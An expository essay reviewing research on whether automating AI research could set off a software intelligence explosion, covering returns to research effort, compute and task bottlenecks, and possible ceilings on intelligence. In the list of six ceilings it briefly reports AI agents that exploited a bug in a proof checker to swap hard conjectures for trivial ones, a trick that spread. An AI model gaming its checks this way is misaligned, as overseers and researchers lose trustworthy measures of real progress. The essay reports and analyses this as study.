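Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of such a loop is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose r is 1.2, but doubling the quality of AI software today raises research effort by only 10 percent, or about 0.14 doublings. The loop's strength is then 0.14 times 1.2, or about 0.17, which is about a sixth of what an intelligence explosion requires. This example does not rule out an explosion later, because the loop would be strong enough if AI did all the research and r stayed at 1.2.

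Based on their own rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues agree with Naam that the loop is currently too weak, but they find that it appears to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Naam doubts that full automation would solve the problem, because the diminishing returns would remain. For his whole gap to persist under full automation, r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2, which is far below every central estimate from software and close only to the figure that excludes all gains from scale. His better argument is that adding agents gives logarithmic returns, which would make λ fall as the workforce grows. An r of 1.2 measured at the current workforce size would then not hold for a workforce a thousand times as large.

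The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, and every estimate of r already accounts for this. Even at an r of 1.89, each doubling of software efficiency takes 44 percent more research than the last.

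### What r means for speed

Chan and colleagues convert Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a forecast. Averaged over the three AI fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. At that value, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings.

Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is the current pace according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

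The forecast is cautious because it leaves out any immediate jump in speed when AI systems take over the research. But it also assumes that r stays constant and that experiments have enough compute. The forecast depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

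The table shows how strongly the result depends on r. It keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months but sets λ to 1, because 1.4 is hard to believe for a much larger workforce.

| r | Estimate | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Chess programs | Never |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 7.6 years |
| 1.26 | Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 2.5 years |
| 1.39 | Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.9 years |
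| 1.89 | Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 years |

Just above the threshold, small differences in r greatly change the waiting time. It is five years shorter at an r of 1.26 than at 1.07, and the gap between those values is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these studies.

Chan and colleagues also combine two different rates of progress. Their forecast starts from software that improves about sixfold a year, but it uses Ho and Whitfill's r for language models, which is based on about threefold improvement. Using the faster rate for both would raise r and shorten the forecast timeline.

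### Better evidence

Ho and Whitfill think that economists have got most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest three. Researchers could train models with different combinations of old and new data and algorithms to find out how much progress comes from data. Companies could randomly assign researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. And researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The last experiment needs a very large training run, which few organisations can afford.

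Companies already have the figures needed to fill other gaps. Cunningham and colleagues list quantities that AI companies could measure and share without much difficulty. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. That split can determine whether an estimate falls above or below the threshold. In Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, compute has a weight of two thirds and r is 0.96. With a weight of one third, r would be 1.10.

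Tadepalli would start by measuring how quickly the leading models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The current estimate of this rate comes from the prices of openly available models on a few benchmarks. The companies that run the strongest models could calculate it from their own records.

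## Compute and hard-to-automate tasks as brakes

An r above 1 keeps progress accelerating only if research depends on researchers alone. An AI company also needs chips to test its researchers' ideas, and it may need people for tasks that AI systems can't do. If the supply of either stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, progress can slow even with a high r.

### How a fixed input limits research

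In the Jones equation, L can stand for total research effort instead of the number of researchers. Call that effort F, and let it depend on labour L and experiment compute K. Economists usually combine two such inputs like this:

F = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The two coefficients of one half give the inputs equal weight, and ρ (rho) sets how well one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is 2 and wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

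Suppose a company starts with one unit each of chips and labour, so F equals 1. The chips stay fixed while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2^(−1/ρ). That limit is 2^5, or 32, when ρ is −0.2, but only 2 when ρ is −1.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
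| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If research effort reaches a limit, progress slows rather than holding steady, because ideas keep getting harder to find. In this model, progress accelerates only while r times labour's share is above 1. Labour's share is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises 1 percent. It starts at one half and falls as labour becomes abundant.

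With ρ = −0.2, λ = 1 and β = 0.25, r is 4, which is higher than almost any estimate. Progress speeds up until the software has improved 243-fold, but at that point progress is only 1.9 times as fast as at the start, and it then slows. If labour were the only input, progress would be about 60 times as fast at that point. A sudden thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress ten times as fast, but would also cut labour's share to about 20 percent, so r would have to be above 5 for any further acceleration.

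Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that they range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, that implies a top speed between 2 and 100 times today's. He quotes Epoch AI researchers, who used an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing to argue that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

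### What AI companies' spending shows

A factory is a doubtful guide to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. That gives an equation they can fit to data:

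ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Over the decade, the price of compute (p) fell sharply relative to the wage (w), and research compute per employee (K/H) rose even faster than that relative price fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, is 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes and leave the threshold for r at 1.

In a second version, the input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell, so the price of one such experiment rose relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that staff can't replace large experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of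 zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The gap between the two versions persists when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or the method:

| Data used | σ, with compute as the input | σ, with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
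| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe all of these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling. The ceiling would be distant, at roughly 300 times the starting effort with equal weights.

If σ is below 1, an explosion in their model requires a negative β, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. They find this implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

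The data include only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The worst gap is in research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assume it is a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

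The same shortcut weakens their main argument for the second version. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding model size to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, and it changed drastically. But when research compute is always a third of training compute, model size is already part of the quantity the equation is meant to explain, so adding it would probably shift the estimate whichever version were true.

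### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

The two versions differ on what happens to experiments when software improves. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers. It can also run twice as many experiments, because an experiment on a model of a given capability now needs half the compute. Effort therefore doubles whatever ρ is, and an r above 1 is again enough.

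Now suppose that an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run. Better software makes both the largest model and the experimental models more capable, but the company can't run any more experiments than before, so the ceiling applies again.

Forethought doubts that experiments need to be so large. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Over the past decade, training runs also grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

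That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but some of the progress came from the scale-up itself. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a small experiment would have badly understated it. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have to predict such effects instead of observing them in the next, larger model.

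Better researchers might be able to predict the results of full-size experiments from smaller ones. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor like this doesn't change their conclusions. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, labour would be replacing compute after all.

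Forethought's other replies concern the estimates from other industries:

- Those studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.
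- The studies count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
- Only one route to better AI has to get by without heavy experiments. It could be scaffolding, better experiment design or a cycle in which models produce their own training data.

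Davidson also thinks it implausible that the maximum speed, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, is less than ten times today's, and he doubts that it is less than 30 times. This is a judgement about the point in dispute, though he bases it on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as stopping failed experiments early. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

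A reader's comment on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objects that the formula gives a ceiling only relative to a starting point, and that nothing justifies treating today as the point where the inputs are balanced. Someone in a world with today's chips and one slow researcher could use the same formula to conclude, wrongly, that no amount of extra labour would make research more than a few times as fast. The formula is also symmetric, so it limits the gains from compute as much as the gains from labour. Yet the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. This objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown.

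### Correcting r for the cost of compute

Compute can slow an explosion even if it sets no ceiling. When ρ is 0, effort is K^ε · L^(1−ε), where ε is compute's weight. Effort can then grow without limit as labour grows, but if ε is two thirds, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26 percent. Progress accelerates if (1−ε) · r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate ε from OpenAI's budget. In competitive markets, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute's share 59 percent. Leaving out staff who do no research and adding pay in shares and other research costs raises it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67 percent, so every estimate of r shrinks to a third:

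| Ho and Whitfill's estimate | r | With compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.32 |

After this correction, r would have to be above 3 to clear the threshold. The top of their range for language models is 3.21, only just above that. With equal weights, which Forethought's essay assumes, r would only have to be above 2. Forethought's own range for r, 1 to 4, includes both 2 and 3, so a modest disagreement about the weight of compute can decide the forecast.

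The correction is probably too large. If companies can't hire as many good researchers as they want at the going wage, an additional researcher is worth more than the wage, so labour's true weight is higher than its share of spending. The correction also assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software efficiency instead lets a company run 1.4 times as many useful experiments (half a doubling), the threshold for r falls from 3 to 1.5, which is below the estimate for language models.

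### Tasks that AI can't do

People can be a fixed input too. Tadepalli models research as a range of tasks, each of which is a poor substitute for the others. AI systems can do a share α of them, and people do the rest. On the tasks that AI can do, a unit of compute does the work of ν researchers. Both quantities improve with the level of technology, A:

α = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

μ sets how quickly the human-only share shrinks, η sets how quickly AI labour gets cheaper, and c is a constant. If μ is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in A halves the share of tasks that only people can do.

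A company's research effort can't exceed L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), however much AI labour it has. L is the number of human researchers, and σ now describes how well one task can substitute for another. The table shows this limit as a multiple of the research effort the humans could supply alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 |
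| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

When σ is 0, the whole gain comes from people concentrating on the tasks AI doesn't do. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human work as before. When σ is higher, extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage of work on the others.

The company also can't do more research than its people and AI systems could do if they were all fully interchangeable. With 100 people and AI labour equal to 1,000 more, effort is at most 1,100, even if AI can do almost every task. Tadepalli therefore gets two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability:

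r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if both values are above 1, and the smaller one determines the pace in the long run. r_E is the familiar r, measured by how efficiently AI systems run, and Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07.

Estimating r_C requires knowing how fast the human-only share is shrinking, and nobody publishes that. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The inference needs several assumptions:

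- A model can do every research task up to its time horizon and none that is longer.
- Tasks count in proportion to the hours they take, so one eight-hour task weighs as much as eight one-hour tasks.
- Beyond a few hours, the share of work in tasks longer than a given length follows a power law. Each doubling of the length cuts the share by the same percentage.

Tadepalli estimates the power law's exponent, k, at 1.31 from the 96 METR test tasks that had timed successful human attempts, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. About 46 percent of that growth comes from software and the rest from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. Software alone would therefore shrink the human-only share by 1.16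 log points a year (1.31 × 1.93 × 0.46), taking it from half of all tasks to about 16 percent in a year.

With σ at 0.61 and research effort growing 0.86 log points a year, r_C is 3.45, so capability seems to improve much faster than it needs to. But Tadepalli fitted the power law to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest measured task took 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead lowers r_C by about as much, and doing both lowers it to about 0.5.

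METR's tasks are also easier to define and score than most real research. But the calculation uses only the growth of the time horizon, so r_C is the same if models' horizons on real research are a twelfth as long as on METR's tasks but grow as quickly. The bigger worry is work such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong, because no test has shown that the power law extends to tasks that long.

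In Tadepalli's simulation, r_C has a median of 2.01 and a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The median is well below 3.45 because the plausible ranges for k and σ extend further down than up.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| None | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, so the cost of running AI researchers looks like a tighter limit than the range of tasks they can do. This finding is more robust than the 49 percent figure because it depends on which of the two returns is smaller, not on whether either exceeds 1. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI progress should therefore target efficiency first. At the central estimates, cutting efficiency returns by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion, but the efficiency estimate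 is so uncertain that this figure is hard to act on.

The 49 percent is the share of simulated input combinations that lead to an explosion, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs. Dropping the efficiency estimate that excludes gains from scale, for example, would raise the share of simulations that meet the efficiency condition from 56 to roughly 70 percent. No one has measured σ, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of the whole economy and lets it vary from 0 to 0.83.

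A probability would also have to account for the chance that the model is wrong. The model leaves out experiment compute, and this omission makes an explosion look more likely. But the model also treats an AI system that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions as only an efficiency gain on that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### What growing hardware would change

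All of these limits assume a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI notes that the threshold of 1 for r also depends on this assumption, since research effort can rise faster than software improves if the company keeps adding compute. The table shows how many times a year software would double in the long run if AI did all the research and the company's computing power doubled once a year, for both experiments and AI researchers. It uses the r from chess programs and the r from language models.

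| What research needs | r = 0.83 | r = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 4.9 | Keeps accelerating |
| Labour and compute, with compute's weight at two thirds | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Experiments as a strict bottleneck | 0.8 | 1.9 |

In every case but one, software progress settles into steady exponential growth at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If companies expanded their compute half as quickly, software progress would eventually be half as fast.

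*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes the strict case, in which experiment compute alone drives software progress and a software intelligence explosion is impossible. OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. On that path, the paper forecasts that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

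In their model, the time horizon grows at a constant rate as long as compute does. In METR's updated data, it doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole but every 131 days since 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by as much, something besides compute contributed to the acceleration.

AI could also speed up the growth of compute by helping to design and make chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

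Small contributions from hardware can matter that much because many estimates of r are close to the threshold. At the chess value of 0.83, software progress fades if the chips are fixed, but it would accelerate if each doubling of software quality also led to more than about 15 percent extra computing power. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, even the higher r for language models would require about 44 percent extra computing power per doubling.

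Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result holds even if some tasks can only be done by humans, as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This resembles Tadepalli's capability condition. Their six years also include the months or years it takes to design and manufacture new chips, which a software-only explosion would not need. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, but the loops with higher chances take longer to start.

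## What a limit on intelligence would be

A limit on intelligence is a level of capability that no amount of effort can pass under stated conditions. A shortage of chips, by contrast, slows progress only until more are made. People who argue about limits often leave the conditions out. For example, "AI can't get much smarter than people" could be a claim about today's neural networks, any machine that runs on one power station, or anything that could ever exist. The claim about neural networks could be true even if the other two are false.

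Anyone who proposes a ceiling on intelligence has to specify what it limits and what resources the AI system has. The ceiling could apply to skill at one task or to the range of tasks a single system can do. The resources include computing power, energy, data, time and available methods.

An essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective shows why the first part matters. It argues that people can define a superintelligence but can't build one, because a system that adapts to some problems becomes worse at others. It cites the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready, which prove that an algorithm with an advantage on one class of problems does worse on another. The theorems count every possible problem equally, including those nobody will ever face, and the essay concedes that their assumptions limit how far they apply. But even if the broader principle holds, it limits only a single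 system that does everything, and a company could still run a different specialised system for each problem.

### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an intelligence explosion:

- **Reasoning itself.** Even a perfect reasoner can't predict a fair coin toss or win every game. If it has to move second at Connect Four, it loses to anyone who has memorised the first player's winning strategy. No resource or method can raise this limit.
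- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so a machine that runs on the power of one star can do only so much computing. More stars would raise the limit, but reaching them would take a very long time.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. For example, today's systems can lose much of their time moving data between memory and processors, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out. A different kind of hardware could raise the limit.
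- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best possible program on the same chips. A network with a single layer can't learn to detect whether exactly one of two lights is on, however long it trains, but a network with two layers can.
- **Training data.** A model can't learn skills that its data don't cover. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model that trains on as much text as today's models do, but only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that it could work out general relativity. New observations and experiments would raise this limit.
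- **Early stalling.** Progress may stop well below the other limits because the first system has some weakness it can't fix. In one case study, AI agents that were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker, which let them swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread. Automated researchers who chose their successors by such a test would stop making real progress. A better test or a better starting system could get them going again.

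Ord notes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of reasoning itself, and therefore picture an all-knowing or perfectly rational machine. An explosion could stop much lower, and two explosions could stop at different levels if, for example, one company had better data. Five of the six ceilings can move, so smarter systems could still be possible even if AI progress plateaued.

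### Impossible, out of reach or not worth much

People who predict a limit sometimes mean that no smarter system is possible. The clearest example of such a limit is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, treats simpler ones as more likely, revises these probabilities as it observes the world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The Legg–Hutter score measures an agent's average performance across all these environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. No agent can score higher than AIXI, but computers can only approximate it.

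In other cases a smarter system is possible in principle, but nobody could build it. Chess has a perfect strategy, but finding it by brute force would mean searching all possible lines of play. There are roughly 10^44 possible positions, so a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 billion billion years. Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess. They add that this may matter little, because programs using good approximations already play extremely well.

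It can also happen that a smarter system exists but gains very little from being smarter:

- In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old. People have already solved the game.
- In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise let a forecaster look about 20 days further ahead, and the next 20 days take another thousandfold improvement. In the real atmosphere, errors in small details grow faster, so the gain is smaller. Once forecasters make the best use of their measurements, more intelligence helps only if it leads to better instruments.
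- In drug trials, data are short. Suppose a drug cuts the five-year risk of a heart attack from 10 percent to 8 percent. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and the patients have to live through the five years. If one in ten candidate drugs works, a system that always picked the right one would avoid nine failed trials, but the successful one would still take five years. A reliable early sign of the drug's effect, such as a blood test, would shorten it.

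A limit on one task is weak evidence of a limit on what a system can achieve overall. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns about superintelligence, accepts that AI will have limits and bottlenecks, but argues that human intelligence has many limitations too, and people still reached the moon.

### Why intelligence has no agreed scale

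Ord separates two problems with measuring intelligence. The better-known one is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. Suppose one person speaks ten languages after decades of study, and another speaks two but can learn a new one in a month. The first has more skill, but the AI researcher François Chollet would consider the second more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

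Even if everybody agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are. Chess shows how much depends on this choice. Every 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. The table tracks a program that starts level with a human champion and gains 100 Elo points a year while the champion's strength stays the same. The expected score counts a draw as half a win.

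| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and its expected score levels off just below 100 percent. All three columns describe the same games. Ord writes that such differences between scales often cause confusion, as when papers report that chess programs improve only linearly, in contrast to some other fields.

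Percentages are even less reliable because they depend on where a scale's zero is, and the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. A program that goes from 2,000 to 2,200 has gained 10 percent, but if the inventor of the scale had added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the same improvement would be less than 7 percent. The philosopher David Chalmers relies on percentages when he argues that a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to an increase of well over 10 percent in the next generation of machines.

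IQ has a similar problem because it depends on a person's rank in the population. The highest rank among 8 billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 1,000 would have no definite meaning for a machine.

Some conclusions hold whichever scale researchers choose. Ord shows that if a measure of AI capability goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two scales therefore doesn't change whether there is a singularity, though it can change whether growth is faster than exponential. The choice of scale also doesn't affect whether a best possible system exists, only how far away it seems. A program at a ceiling 100 Elo points above the human champion would score 64 percent against the champion. Whether that is "just above" the champion depends on what the program is for.

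### Infinity without a miracle

Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose an AI system does hour-long tasks, and its accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points a month.

| Month | Accuracy | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92.5% | 13 hours |
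| 2 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 hours |
| 4 | 100% | Infinite |

The accuracy column shows a system that has learned to do one kind of task without mistakes. The last column, taken alone, shows growth that gets faster every month and reaches infinity in the fourth. Ord compares this infinity to the singularity that the first equations gave at the edge of a black hole, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

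METR's time horizon is similar in some ways. Ord writes that if it became infinite, AI systems would complete the kinds of computer tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long the tasks were. They could still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work, and other systems could still solve much harder problems with less computing power.

### Whether more effective compute means more intelligence

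Models of a software intelligence explosion mostly track effective compute, so their forecasts apply to intelligence only if more effective compute produces more of it. In theory it does. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. But in the simplest ones, each equal gain in intelligence takes far more compute than the last. Chess engines became strong by searching selectively, using good rules of thumb about which moves to ignore. Such shortcuts save a lot of compute, but they can also limit how good a system gets, and then more compute doesn't help.

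Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would produce a system that outdoes people at everything. Much recent progress came from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. On tasks where nobody has a reliable way to rate answers, performance may level off however much compute a company uses.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) objects more broadly that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

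He also argues from hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years, which many people would find hard to believe. If intelligence rises more slowly than transistor counts, its exponential growth needs faster-than-exponential growth in computing resources. He writes only "Don't ask" about hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time.

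The scale problem weakens the evidence from games because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting is a poor test of intelligence because the atmosphere is chaotic. If errors double at a fixed rate, even an ideal forecaster needs exponentially better measurements to extend its forecasts linearly.

Thorstad anticipates the complaint about measures and invites his opponents to name a better one that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon is a candidate, since it has grown exponentially for years. But he also asks them to explain why a rise on their chosen scale should bring a proportional rise in the ability to design AI systems, or in power over the world. This is harder to explain, since having ten times the odds of winning at chess, for example, does not make a program ten times as good at anything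 else.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to such critics by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that doubling a model's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good. A co-author replied that a company that copies its AI researcher wants to work on many tasks at once, not to get a more accurate answer to one. The commenter then asked whether five copies of ChatGPT would produce research ideas five times as good. The co-author's reply defends the forecast of a labour explosion, but it doesn't show that any individual system becomes smarter.

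Ability can also accelerate when returns to compute are slow. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to a system's ability, measured in something like Elo points. If r is above 1 and the doublings come faster and faster, ability also rises at an increasing rate. The models predict faster-than-exponential growth in resources when r is above 1, though Thorstad treats such growth as far-fetched. His objection is therefore strongest if r is below 1 or falls early, and he gives separate reasons to expect that, including the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

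If Thorstad is right, progress will be slower than many people expect, though it need not stop, because the returns shrink with every tenfold increase in compute but never reach zero. Shrinking returns combined with limited resources do put a ceiling on intelligence. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that an IQ of 3,000 may be beyond even a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 IQ points. Going from 150 to 3,000 would take 285 tenfold increases, or 10^285 times as much compute, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

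### What "just above human level" could mean

Someone who expects AI to level off just above human level may have any of several comparisons in mind.

The lowest bar is the median person. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that roughly matches the median person on most mental tasks. A limit on intelligence itself can't be just above this level, since many people already exceed it.

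Matching the best expert is a much higher bar, especially if it means the best expert in every field rather than just one. A chess program can beat the world champion and be useless at everything else. A system that matched the best lawyer, the best chemist and the best programmer would be more capable than any person who has ever lived, even if it surpassed none of them in their own field. Genewein and colleagues would place such a system between AGI and superintelligence.

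The highest bar is humanity working together. Genewein and colleagues come close to it by defining superintelligence as a system that, on virtually every kind of task, outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, because better tools let people do more and would keep raising the bar. Without that rule, people could in principle pass any test by first building a superintelligence and having it solve the problem.

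A limit on the intelligence of individual AI systems would not necessarily limit groups of them, since a company could still run millions of copies at that level. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence if such groups are included.

People who believe in a singularity often have in mind machines far beyond any of these thresholds. Thorstad quotes one pair of researchers who set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, a figure that means little without a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers describes a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Even if such a machine is impossible, an AI system could outperform every research institute and company in the world.

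## The argument that a ceiling is unlikely to sit just above human level

A ceiling on intelligence could lie anywhere above the most capable people. The best-known argument against a ceiling just above them is that the limits on human brains have nothing to do with the limits on what is possible. It has four steps:

1. Physics, mathematics or a shortage of resources sets any ceiling on intelligence.
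2. Evolution set the level of human intelligence, under limits on skull size, energy, the speed of nerve cells and time.
3. Nobody knows of a link between the two.
4. A ceiling just above human level would therefore be a coincidence.

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think people are near a limit. He writes that "it would be surprising if evolution happened to have recently hit or come close" to such a limit.

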